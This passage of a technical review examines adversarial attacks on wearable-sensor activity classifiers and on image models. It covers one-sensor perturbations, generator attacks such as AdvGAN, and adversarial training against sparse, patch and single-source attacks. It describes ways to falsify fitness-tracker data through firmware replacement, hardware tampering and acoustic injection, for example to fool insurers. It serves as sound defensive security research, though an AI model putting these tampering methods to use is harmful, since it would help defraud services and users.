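The 2025 preprint divides the MHealth channels into eight groups, such as the ankle accelerometer or the chest electrocardiogram. The attacker changes only one group at a time and tries to make the model output each of the twelve activities, which gives 96 combinations. The target is again a long short-term memory network trained on eight people and tested on two.

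The attack starts with PGD with momentum, in which each step uses earlier gradients as well as the current one. It runs up to 100 steps from each of three random starting points. If PGD fails, the attack switches to a version of Carlini-Wagner. The experiment used up to 50 windows per combination, all of which the model had classified correctly before the attack. The overall success rate was 96.46%.

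| Sensor under attack | Channels | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle accelerometer | 3 | 99.83% |
| Wrist accelerometer | 3 | 99.50% |
| Chest accelerometer | 3 | 97.83% |
| Gyroscopes (ankle, wrist) | 3 each | 96.67–99.00% |
| Magnetometers (ankle, wrist) | 3 each | 91.00–95.50% |
| Chest electrocardiogram | 2 | 92.33% |

The electrocardiogram result is the most surprising, because this sensor records the heart's electrical activity and the 21 unaltered motion channels contain ample information about what the person is doing. A model that ignored the electrocardiogram would probably lose little accuracy and would be immune to this attack. The high success rate therefore points to a weakness in the trained model rather than a lack of reliable data, and a better training method might remove that weakness.

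The preprint also compares target labels, which the transfer experiments did not. Sitting, lying down and walking were the hardest labels to produce, with success rates of 87% to 92%. Climbing stairs, knee bends and jumping reached 100%, and running was above 95%. By this measure, an insurance customer would find it easier to fake running than sitting.

This attacker controls fewer channels than the one in the 2022 experiments but has much more information, because he computes gradients on the complete window, including data from the sensors he has not hijacked. The attack can start only once the window is complete, and it took an average of 2.42 seconds per window on a powerful graphics card. It is therefore useful for finding weaknesses in a model, but it does not demonstrate a live attack. The attacker's access to every sensor also makes it a demanding test of a defence, since a generator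 with data from only one sensor is unlikely to do better under the same cap.

Most of the perturbations' energy was below 5 Hz, in the same range as ordinary human movement, so a filter that removes high-frequency noise would not stop them.

### How large were the changes?

The preprint presents its combined attack as a clear improvement on its two components, with 96.46% success compared with 89.15% for PGD and 51.27% for a basic Carlini-Wagner attack. But its table of methods lists a budget of 0.2 for PGD alone and 0.6 for the combined attack, while a separate list of settings gives 0.6 for the improved PGD as well. If the budgets did differ, some or all of the gain over PGD could come from allowing changes three times as large.

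A budget of 0.6 is also very large if each channel runs from 0 to 1, as the preprint states, because it would let the attacker move a reading by 60% of the range seen in training. The preprint nevertheless calls the changes stealthy, at 1.7% of the data range. That percentage is the average Euclidean length of the perturbations, 23.1, divided by a data span of 1,359.75. Data scaled from 0 to 1 cannot have such a span, and the calculation compares a total over a whole window with the range of a single value.

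A fairer calculation spreads the length over the values that the attacker changed. Three channels with 500 readings each contain 1,500 values, so the typical change is

$$\frac{23.1}{\sqrt{1500}} \approx 0.60$$

The changes use the entire budget at practically every reading. For PGD alone, the preprint reports an average length of 24.7, slightly more than a budget of 0.6 permits on three channels. It also gives the target model's clean accuracy as 94.3% in one place and 98.22% in another. The results make it likely that large changes to one sensor can control an undefended model, but the exact percentages need independent confirmation.

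None of the preprint's target models had adversarial training. The preprint estimates that adversarial training with a budget of 0.8 on the ankle accelerometer could reduce the attack's success rate there from 99.83% to between 85% and 90%, but no experiment supports this estimate.

The preprint suggests redundant sensors as another defence, because perturbations transferred poorly between sensors. A perturbation made for one sensor succeeded in 28% to 42% of cases when applied to another of the same type, for example from the chest accelerometer to the wrist accelerometer. Between different types, the rate was about 3%. However, an attacker who has hijacked the wrist sensor would compute a perturbation for that sensor, so it would not need to transfer. The target model also had seven unaltered groups of sensors in every test, and this redundancy did not protect it. Low transfer would help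 mainly against an attacker who has to prepare without knowing which sensor he will control.

### A generator against a retrained model

In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) trained a generator against a defended model, a test that both one-sensor experiments lack. However, their attacker can change every channel.

They call their attack a backdoor, which usually means that the attacker interferes with training so that the model later responds to a hidden trigger. However, they train their classifiers on clean data and do not alter them afterwards. Their "trigger" is a perturbation that the generator computes for each new window, so the attack targets a finished model. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) deals with an attack on the training data itself, in which the attacker changes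 activity labels, for instance from standing to sitting.

Chathoth and Lee trained the generator to produce a chosen label while keeping its changes small:

$$\mathcal{L} = J(\theta,\; x+G(x),\; C) + \lambda\|G(x)\|_2^2$$

The weight λ sets the penalty for large changes, but there is no cap ε on their size. The paper assumes that the attacker sees only the model's outputs. But training passes the error back from those outputs to the generator, which normally requires the model's gradients. An attacker without the gradients would need a substitute model or many queries to estimate them.

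The tests used two activity datasets, MotionSense and UCI, and a gait dataset, where the model decides whether two recordings of walking come from the same person. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average change per value.

| Attack | Gait | MotionSense | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise between −1 and 1 | 7%, 0.50 | 20%, 0.50 | 67%, 0.50 |
| Generator trained on the classifier's training data | 91%, 0.22 | 98%, 0.08 | 97%, 0.09 |
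| Generator trained on a separate tenth of the data | 54%, 0.52 | 95%, 0.77 | 96%, 0.74 |

When the generator had access to the classifier's training data, it succeeded far more often than random noise and with much smaller changes. When it had only separate data, its success rate on the activity models stayed high, but the average change was eight to ten times as large and exceeded the change made by the noise. Chathoth and Lee describe the changes in this test as minimal, but that description fits their main results better. Lacking the classifier's training data can therefore make an attack more conspicuous even when it barely affects the success rate.

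The defence was to retrain the gait model on inputs altered by the finished generator. The retrained model classified 94.12% of such inputs correctly, close to the original model's accuracy of 95.66% on clean data. But when a new generator was trained against the retrained model, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 91% before the defence.

The defence showed almost no benefit in the adaptive test, although a static test would have suggested that it had solved the problem. But retraining once on the output of a fixed generator is much weaker than the usual adversarial training, which creates new attacks against the model as it changes. The gait model could learn to recognise patterns in one generator's output without becoming robust to other perturbations of the same size. A model trained with PGD might do considerably better. Chathoth and Lee also do not report how large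 the new generator's changes were. Without a cap, it may have succeeded partly by making larger changes.

This is still the closest available test of a trained generator against a defended model for body-worn sensors, although the model recognises people rather than activities and the attacker controls all six channels. Nobody has yet repeated it with a generator confined to one device.

### Evidence from real devices

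In all of these experiments, the researchers altered stored recordings. Security research on fitness trackers and motion sensors shows that attackers can also make real devices report false values.

Classen, Wegemer and colleagues (2018), in *Anatomy of a Vulnerable Fitness Tracking System*, found that someone within wireless range could replace the software on some Fitbit models without the owner's consent. The altered software could, for example, multiply the step count. The researchers note that some insurers reward customers who share proof of exercise. Fitbit began releasing fixes in October 2017, after they had reported the flaws, so the findings don't show whether current products are vulnerable.

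Attackers with access to the hardware can also falsify sensor data. Fereidooni, Classen and colleagues (2017) used such access to get around a tracker's encryption and send Fitbit's servers false data that appeared legitimate. Kurniawan also cites Monjur and colleagues, who demonstrated that someone with physical access to a sensor can manipulate its data by modifying the hardware.

The Fitbit work mostly concerned step counts and similar totals, while an activity model may receive the raw readings. Software that controls a device can presumably falsify both, but none of these demonstrations used the false data to attack an activity classifier.

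Sound can affect a sensor without any change to the device. An accelerometer measures the movement of a tiny mass on springs, and sound at the right pitch makes this mass vibrate. *WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. Sound could make 75% of the models report false fluctuating readings and 65% report false constant ones. Sound from a five-dollar speaker made a Fitbit count 3,000 false steps an hour.

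An attacker can control a sensor much less precisely with sound than with software. Trippel and colleagues model the measured signal as the true acceleration plus a wave, so the attacker can choose the wave's strength and timing but cannot set each reading independently. *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) notes that few earlier sound attacks had achieved effective control over sensors in real systems, partly because those attacks ignored small drifts in the rate at which a device takes readings. A perturbation that needs a precise value at each of 500 moments would be difficult to deliver with sound.

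### What a realistic budget looks like

According to the preprint, the MHealth accelerometers measure from −6 to 6 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. If this range is scaled to −1 to 1, a training budget of 0.1 covers changes of up to 0.6 g. A hijacked device can change a reading by up to 12 g, twenty times the largest change covered in training.

The attacker may still want to avoid suspicious values, because the service could reject readings that are physically impossible or that disagree with the other sensors. Such checks would limit the attack, but unlike ε, they would not set a fixed cap on how much each reading can change. Replacing the ankle data with a real recording of someone cycling would change many readings by far more than 0.1, yet each reading would look normal on its own.

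Training against sound attacks needs yet another kind of limit, because the changes can be large but must have the shape of a wave that the speaker and sensor can produce. A uniform budget allows many small perturbations that sound cannot create and excludes strong waves that it can. A developer worried mainly about sound could train directly on the waves that sound can create, a much smaller set to search.

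The method of tampering also determines which sensors form a risk group. Someone who modifies the hardware controls only the device he has handled, but a software flaw affects every device of the same model, and the preprint identifies all three MHealth devices as Shimmer2 units. Kurniawan and colleagues define the attack so that the attacker may control all sensors that share a vulnerability, but their experiment hijacks only the ankle device. A remote attacker who found a flaw in the Shimmer2 software might be able to take over all 23 channels, leaving the model with no unaltered sensor.

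## Generator-based attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers

Kurniawan and colleagues claim that generator-based attacks succeed more often than FGSM and Carlini-Wagner against adversarially trained models. The claim comes from work on image classification by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), whose *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* introduced AdvGAN. AdvGAN beat the other two attacks in nearly all of their comparisons, but it fooled the defended models on fewer than a third of the images, and most of the tests were static.

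### How AdvGAN works

The attacker trains two networks against a fixed target model. The generator *G* takes an image *x* and outputs a perturbation. The discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an image is real rather than altered. For a chosen wrong label *C*, the generator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta, x+G(x), C)\right] + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)\right]$$

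The first term is low when the target model outputs *C*. The weights α and β set the importance of the other two terms. The second is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1-D(x+G(x))\right)\right]$$

The discriminator tries to raise this value and the generator tries to lower it. Suppose *D* gives a real image a probability of 0.9 and an altered one 0.2. The sum is then −0.33. If the generator improves until the altered image gets 0.6, the sum falls to −1.02. (In practice, Xiao and colleagues used a least-squares version of this term because it trains more stably.)

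The third term penalises perturbations whose Euclidean length exceeds *c*, but it does not cap the change to individual pixels. In a digit image of 784 pixels, a perturbation of length 3 could change every pixel by 0.11 or nine pixels by 1. The experiments therefore also capped the change to each pixel with the usual L∞ budget, 0.3 for MNIST digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

Each part of AdvGAN's loss raised its success rate against an undefended digit classifier. The rate was 98.3% with the full loss, 91.1% without the discriminator, and 86.2% when a plain penalty on the perturbation's length also replaced the threshold *c*. The trained generator produced 1,000 examples in under a hundredth of a second, while the optimisation attack took more than three hours.

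### Success rates on defended models

Xiao and colleagues defended each classifier in three ways: FGSM training, ensemble adversarial training (which adds attacks made for other networks), and the iterative training of Mądry and colleagues. The table gives AdvGAN's success rate, with the higher of the FGSM and Carlini-Wagner rates in brackets. The attacker knew the original model's parameters in the first five rows but not in the last two.

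| Target | FGSM training | Ensemble training | Iterative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 8.0% (4.6%) | 6.3% (4.2%) | 5.6% (4.4%) |
| Digits, model B | 7.2% (6.0%) | 5.8% (3.2%) | 6.6% (9.0%) |
| Digits, model C | 18.7% (3.0%) | 13.5% (2.2%) | 12.6% (1.9%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 16.0% (13.1%) | 14.3% (10.3%) | 29.5% (22.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.3% (7.6%) | 13.9% (8.4%) | 20.8% (14.9%) |
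| Digits, model B, black-box | 11.5% (3.5%) | 10.3% (3.4%) | 12.2% (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, black-box | 16.0% (13.6%) | 12.5% (10.5%) | 24.3% (23.0%) |

AdvGAN was more successful in 20 of the 21 comparisons, and FGSM did better only against model B with iterative training. However, AdvGAN's success rate was at most 20.8% against any of the defences, compared with 99.3% against the undefended Wide ResNet.

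In these static tests, Xiao and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know about the defence, so they trained the generator on the original model and fed its output to the defended one. The table therefore measures how well attacks transfer and does not show how well the defended models would withstand a generator trained against them.

The attacks had equal budgets, but the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, and examples made this way tend to transfer poorly, as they did on MHealth. AdvGAN's loss, by contrast, does not favour smaller changes once their length is below *c*. The table also omits PGD, the obvious iterative attack to compare with AdvGAN.

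The black-box comparison was uneven in another way. FGSM and Carlini-Wagner had to transfer from a different network, while AdvGAN could query the target. It used these queries in two alternating steps:

1. Train the generator against a substitute model.
2. Query the target with the original and altered images, and train the substitute to reproduce the answers.

This had success rates of about 80% on undefended photograph classifiers, compared with 10% to 13% for building the substitute once from clean images. Some of AdvGAN's lead in the black-box rows may come from the queries rather than the generator.

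Iterative training protected all three digit models better than FGSM training when the attacker knew the original parameters, but it protected both photograph classifiers less well. FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks show the same reversal on photographs, so it is not specific to generators. One likely reason is that iterative training makes the model less accurate on unaltered photographs. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 12.7% of them, and such errors may be counted in the attacks' success rates. A static test also does not expose gradient masking, the main weakness of single-step training.

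### The MNIST challenge

A public competition provides a better test. For the *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier against an iterative attack with a budget of 0.3 and invited others to attack it. They published the code but at first kept the trained parameters secret. Competitors submitted altered versions of the 10,000 test digits.

AdvGAN came first in this black-box round, reducing the defended classifier's accuracy to 92.76%. The attack made the classifier mislabel 724 digits, 78 more than the runner-up did.

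Xiao and colleagues also attacked the challenge's public robust network, this time with access to the model itself. The secret network was trained with the same code, and its parameters became public after the black-box round.

| Attack | Network | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on three separately trained robust copies | Secret, black-box | 93.54% |
| AdvGAN | Secret, black-box | 92.76% |
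| PGD, as run by Xiao and colleagues | Public | 93.66% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Public | 91.69% |
| AdvGAN | Public | 88.93% |
| PGD, 100 steps | Secret, after release | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | Secret, after release | 89.62% |
| Best entry up to 2022 (Guided Local Attack) | Secret, after release | 88.00% |

AdvGAN caused many more errors than PGD on the public network, probably because PGD had too few attempts at each image. Random restarts alone lowered the secret network's accuracy under PGD by almost three points, to within a point of AdvGAN's result on the public network. AdvGAN's lead is therefore weak evidence that generators find perturbations that gradient attacks miss.

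One pass through AdvGAN's generator lowered accuracy about as much as 5,000 gradient steps per image, which is impressive. But it did not defeat the defence, because the classifier kept almost 89% accuracy against a generator with access to it, within the perturbation budget used in training. White-box attacks over the next four years brought accuracy only about a percentage point lower than that on its sister network.

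### Later generators

In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) gave the generator the target model's internal features instead of the image. They again trained the generator on the undefended model. Their success rates against defended models were between 20% and 43%, higher than AdvGAN's. However, they penalised large changes without stating a numerical cap, so the two attacks may not have had equal perturbation budgets.

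Their results for each defence are unreliable because the original AdvGAN figures for ensemble and iterative training are swapped in their table. If they made the same mistake for their own attack, its highest rate, 43.2%, belongs to ensemble training rather than iterative training.

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) presents a generator for an attacker who cannot even query the target. The attacker trains the generator against a stand-in classifier, which learns at the same time to label the altered images correctly. The generator therefore has to find perturbations that still work after the stand-in has adapted, which should make them more likely to work on an unknown model.

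The table gives error rates under attacks from other models, all with equal L∞ budgets. The gradient column gives the error rate for the strongest gradient attack on each network.

| Defended target | No attack | Gradient attack | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ensemble training (4 networks) | 0.7–1.8% | 22.8–84.4% | 50.0–86.7% |
| Digits, PGD training | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble training (4 networks) | 12.8–21.5% | 28.8–42.2% | 41.4–52.2% |
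| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 12.9% | 17.2% | 21.6% |

The generator was the strongest attack on every target, but the training method mattered much more than the type of attack. Against PGD-trained classifiers, the generator added only 5.1 points to the error rate on digits and 8.7 on photographs. A direct attack is far more damaging, as twenty steps of PGD raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' similar CIFAR-10 classifier by about 40 points. Access to the model would therefore help an attacker much more than replacing a transferred gradient attack with a generator.

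Bose and colleagues also prove that the best generator of size-limited perturbations against logistic regression produces exactly the FGSM perturbation, so it has no advantage there over the simplest gradient attack.

*AT-GAN* (2019) makes the stronger claim that adversarial training against specific attacks gives little robustness to its generator. The attack had white-box access and, on average, the highest success rate on the defended models. But its examples are "non-constrained", meaning they do not have to stay within ε of an existing image. Because they can lie outside the perturbation budget that the defence covers, their success does not show that the defence fails within that budget.

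A more recent successor, *PAR-AdvGAN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), applies the generator several times. The paper found that repeating AdvGAN's step makes the perturbation grow quickly, because each step ignores the original image. PAR-AdvGAN's generator therefore receives both the original and the current altered image, and its loss penalises both the latest change and the total distance from the original. The paper reports higher success rates than AdvGAN and several gradient attacks, at up to 335.5 images a second. The three defended targets selected for the tests all came from ensemble adversarial training, the weaker defence in the experiments of Bose and colleagues, so success against them would not imply a similar result against PGD training.

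### A generator as the training attack

The natural defence against generator-based attacks is to train the classifier against a generator. *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee and colleagues, 2017) proposed training the two in turn. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) justifies using a generator on the grounds that repeated gradient attacks tend to produce similar perturbations, while a generator might explore the allowed perturbations more widely.

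Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10. Their objective replaces the exact inner maximum, the worst perturbation for each image, with the output of an attacker network *g* that has parameters φ:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\left(\theta,\; x_i + g_\phi(\cdot),\; y_i\right)$$

A function in the last layer of the generator *g* keeps every change within ε. For each batch of images, *g* produces perturbations, an update to its parameters φ raises the classifier's loss, and an update to the classifier's parameters θ lowers it. The generator can therefore adapt as the classifier improves, which it cannot do when the classifier is retrained on a finished generator's output.

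Jiang and colleagues compared three attackers. The first receives only the image, as AdvGAN does. The second also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image. The third applies the second's network twice, recomputing the gradient in between. The table gives the accuracy of the classifiers trained against each attacker, with a dash where the comparison has no figure. "Own attacker" is the network that the classifier was trained against.

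| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner | Own attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (published result) | 87.3% | 47.0% | – | – | – |
| Generator, image only | 94.5% | 0.01% | – | – | – |
| Generator with gradient | 85.8% | 51.2% | 47.7% | 53.5% | 49.7% |
| Generator with gradient, two steps | 85.4% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

Training against the image-only generator gave no protection from PGD. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the missing gradient, which would have given the attacker information about how the classifier had changed. Without it, *g* can adapt only through slow updates to its own parameters, and the classifier probably changes faster than *g* can follow. The network's high clean accuracy, similar to that of an ordinary network, fits this explanation.

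Classifiers trained against the gradient-fed attackers resisted PGD slightly better than the published PGD-trained network. The comparison on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, is better controlled because Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD baseline themselves. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 23.8% for that baseline, 28.7% for training with the one-step attacker and 31.0% with the two-step attacker. On CIFAR-10, one training pass through the data took 618 seconds with the one-step attacker and 1,311 seconds with PGD.

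These robust accuracies may be somewhat too high. Each PGD run started almost exactly at the original image, and the MNIST challenge shows that varied starting points can do much more damage. The choice of attack also made a large difference. When Jiang and colleagues used another form of adversarial training as the baseline, the network was 75.3% accurate under 20-step PGD but 61.7% under 100 steps of Carlini-Wagner.

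The gradient-fed attackers need the target's gradient for every new image, so they are also not generator-based attacks in the sense used here and are closer to gradient attacks with a learned step. In an example image, the two-step attacker's perturbation was much smoother than that of FGSM or PGD, yet the classifier trained against this attacker resisted PGD. Training on one style of perturbation can therefore protect against another if the attacker used in training searches well enough within the perturbation budget.

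The "own attacker" column does not show whether a new generator would succeed, because that attacker trained while the classifier was still changing. A real attacker could train a generator against the finished classifier for as long as they liked. Such a generator succeeded in Chathoth and Lee's gait experiment, but they retrained their model only once and put no cap on the new generator, so a defence that feeds gradients to its generator might do much better. A fair test would freeze the classifier, train several new generators against it under the same cap and take the worst result for each input.

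### What carries over to time series

Generators can match gradient attacks on undefended time-series models. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) trained generators against recurrent, convolutional and transformer classifiers on three single-channel, two-class datasets. They report success comparable to that of FGSM and its iterative version, with less time per attack. During training, the perturbation is ε times a smooth function with values between −1 and 1. The attack uses only the sign of that function, so every reading moves by exactly ε, as in FGSM.

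One version trains the generator to imitate perturbations precomputed by an iterative gradient attack. The attacker needs the target's gradients only once, to compute those perturbations. Defenders have little reason to expect new kinds of perturbation from this generator, because it approximates the attack that iterative adversarial training already uses.

The image results suggest that, against an activity model trained with PGD, a generator capped at the same ε on all channels should do about as much damage as a strong PGD attack on the same windows. The attacker's advantage in using a generator is speed. A developer can estimate the risk using PGD with many restarts, then train a generator against the finished model as a check. If the generator does clearly better, the most likely explanation is that the PGD test was too weak.

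The evidence favours PGD over an image-only generator as the training attack. Gradient-fed attackers might be a little better, but their main advantage in the image experiments was shorter training time, and activity models are usually small enough to train with PGD.

These experiments give no basis for estimating how accurate a twelve-activity model would be under attack. PGD-trained classifiers kept about 89% accuracy on digits but only about half on photographs, and the time-series datasets in *GENADA* are simpler than MHealth. All of these generators could also alter the whole input, so the results do not show how a model would fare against an uncapped attack through one hijacked device.

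## Attacks on part of the input of adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training with a uniform budget does not cover the large changes that a hijacked device can make to its own readings. The available measurements of this gap come from other kinds of classifier, mostly for images. In those measurements, training on small changes across the whole input usually helped little against large changes to a few parts of it, while training on such concentrated attacks helped much more.

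### When one kind of robustness costs another

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one model can resist both kinds of change. They limited concentrated changes by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. With a limit of 2, an attacker can change one value by 2, or 2,000 values by 0.001 each.

They prove that the two kinds of robustness can conflict, using an artificial task with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the label. Many weak features each lean slightly towards it, and together they are very informative. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.02 times the label. The sum of the weak features then has the correct sign 97.7% of the time. An attacker can reverse the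 weak features' lean by shifting each by 0.04, or reverse the strong feature by changing it by 2.

| Classifier uses | Clean | Weak features reversed | Strong feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

In each row, the two accuracies under attack add up to 100%. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this is true of every classifier. If the attacker reverses the weak features of a +1 input, the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones −1. If the attacker reverses the strong feature of a −1 input, the result looks the same. Any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against both attacks.

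The proof applies only if the two attacks between them make every feature misleading. Small changes to all the MHealth channels may leave much of the chest and wrist information intact, so the conflict could be much weaker on MHealth.

On CIFAR-10, it was indeed milder. With pixel values from 0 to 1, Tramèr and Boneh allowed either an L∞ change of 4/255 or an L1 change of 7.8. The L1 budget can move about eight of an image's 3,072 values across their whole range. The L∞ budget allows a much larger total change, 48, but only if the attacker spreads it evenly across all the values. The last column of the table counts an image as correct only if the model withstands both attacks.

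| Training attack | Clean | L∞ attack | L1 attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The model trained on small changes across the whole input (L∞) kept only 16.4% accuracy against concentrated changes (L1). The L1-trained model did much better against the L∞ attack. Training on both attacks lowered accuracy against each by 4 to 5 points compared with the model trained on that attack alone, and hardly affected clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that random restarts might lower these robust accuracies, but Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts for their main gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

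The results on MNIST digits were worse. A model trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3 was 91.1% accurate under that attack but only 12.1% accurate under L1 attacks with a budget of 10, about the same as an undefended model. Tramèr and Boneh also trained a model on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together. It withstood all three on only 52.4% of the digits.

Gradient attacks alone would have missed much of this weakness. The L∞-trained model was 66.9% accurate under a gradient-based L1 attack, but only 15.0% accurate under an attack that uses just the output labels. Tramèr and Boneh traced the difference to the network's first layer, which had learned to filter out pixel values below about 0.3. Most pixels in a digit image are black, with a value of 0. Raising one slightly has almost no effect, so the gradient doesn't reveal that raising it past the threshold can change the model's answer.

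An activity model trained with a uniform budget could learn similar thresholds. A PGD attack on the ankle channels might then fail even though larger changes to those channels would succeed. Developers should therefore also try attacks that need no gradient, such as replacing the ankle data with a recording of another activity.

An attacker can also combine two kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model on L∞ changes and on small rotations and shifts of the image. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix them within a shared budget. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. An attacker who hijacks one device and slightly disturbs the others might gain similarly little from the combination, but nobody has measured this on sensor data.

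### Patches, stickers and sparse changes

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested adversarial training against digitally simulated attacks that cover part of an image: patterned eyeglass frames in face recognition, stickers on stop signs, and square patches on either kind of image. A mask marks the pixels the attacker may change, just as the sensor mask *B* marks the channels of a hijacked device.

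The eyeglass frames covered 6.5% of the pixels. Even the most robust models from standard adversarial training were less than 40% accurate under strong attacks and less than 70% accurate on clean inputs. The table gives accuracy under the other attacks for the models that Wu and colleagues selected for comparison. They trained the models in the second row with PGD, raising the budget in stages to 16/255.

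| Training | Stickers on stop signs | Patch on 10% of a traffic sign | Patch on 10% of a face | Patch on 20% of a face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.0% | 58.6% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| Small changes everywhere | 42.5% | 70.2% | 34.4% | 23.5% |
| Attacked rectangles | 90.5% | 88.4% | 97.8% | 81.2% |

Standard adversarial training helped moderately on traffic signs, but against the smaller face patch it did worse than no defence. The sticker test used only 40 signs, so each sign counts for 2.5 percentage points. Even so, the gap between the last two rows is far too large to come from a few signs.

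Adversarial training did protect the face model in the second row against the kind of attack used in training. The model was 73.6% accurate under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, which reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that this was the wrong attack to train on for defending against attacks on part of the input.

For the last row, they trained on rectangles of adversarial noise that covered about 10% of a face or 5% of a sign. Computing an attack takes two steps:

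1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the image and find the position where it raises the loss most.
2. Run PGD inside the rectangle at that position, with a budget of half the pixel range.

If PGD starts from the mid-grey rectangle, this budget lets it reach any pixel value. The rectangle is then a close equivalent of a hijacked sensor, which can send any reading in its range.

Rectangle training gave the face model no protection against small changes across the whole image. At a budget of 4/255, the model trained on 100-by-50-pixel rectangles was 1.1% accurate, compared with 1.7% for the undefended model. Rectangle training helped somewhat on traffic signs. A developer who expects both rectangle attacks and small changes across the whole image has to train on both.

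Sparse attacks also change only a few values, but the attacker can pick them anywhere in the input. *SparseFool* (2018) found that training on L∞ changes did not significantly improve robustness to its sparse attack, which still needed to change only 2.44% of the pixels. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found some robustness in L∞-trained models when the sparse changes also had to be hard to see. That requirement limits the size of each change, which makes the attack more like those used in training, but an attacker who hijacks a sensor does not face this limit.

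As with uniform changes, training on sparse attacks works only if the attack is good at finding changes that cause errors. In *Sparse-PGD* (2024), models trained with an older sparse version of PGD did poorly under stronger sparse attacks, while models trained with the paper's own attack were the most robust. *Sparse-PGD* also reports signs of gradient masking across sparse attacks. A random search, given enough attempts, did more damage to L∞-trained models than any of the gradient-based sparse attacks.

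### One attacked source in a model that combines three

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022, a different team from the one behind SecureSense) tests the closest analogue to a hijacked device. It attacks one source at a time in models that combine three. One task is to recognise activities in EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of first-person videos of people working in kitchens. The model receives video frames, the motion between frames, and sound, and names the action with a verb and a noun.

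Each source has its own network, the feature extractor, which turns the raw input into a short list of features *z*<sub>i</sub>. Yang and colleagues trained these extractors on clean data and then left them unchanged. They added two parts:

- The detector compares the three sets of features and outputs four probabilities: one for each source having been altered, and one for no alteration.
- Four small fusion networks combine the features. Three of them each leave out one source, and the fourth uses all three.

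The detector's probabilities *o*<sub>i</sub> serve as weights for the outputs *e*<sub>i</sub> of the fusion networks:

$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i(z)\, e_i(z)$$

If the detector is certain that the sound is false, only the fusion network without sound counts.

For each training clip, PGD attacks the whole current model three times, altering a different source each time. The detector learns to identify the altered source, and the fusion networks learn to classify the action correctly from the clean clip and all three altered versions. This is adversarial training with three masks, but it updates only the later part of the model.

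The table gives the accuracy for the 126 verbs. The middle two designs were also trained on attacks through each source. One adds a linear layer after joining the features, and the other, called gating, learns how much weight to give each source. The last row shows models trained without the attacked source, which gives an estimate of the best accuracy possible with the remaining sensors.

| Fusion method | Training | Clean | Video attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
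|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features | Clean | 59.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Averaged predictions | Clean | 56.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Joined features, linear layer | Three masks | 61.2% | 22.3% | 25.4% | 20.4% |
| Gating | Three masks | 60.9% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 21.3% |
| Detector | Three masks | 61.5% | 48.0% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| Two remaining sources | Clean | – | 55.8% | 50.0% | 53.9% |

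One false source completely defeated an ordinary model, even though the other two were enough for a correct answer about half the time. Training with three masks helped every design without lowering clean accuracy. The detector design gained most, coming within eight points of the two-source models. This defence depends on the detector, since accuracy under attack fell to zero when Yang and colleagues replaced its output with random guesses.

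The attacks were adaptive, but PGD ran for only ten steps, so a longer attack with random restarts might be more effective. An attack applied directly to the extracted features gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

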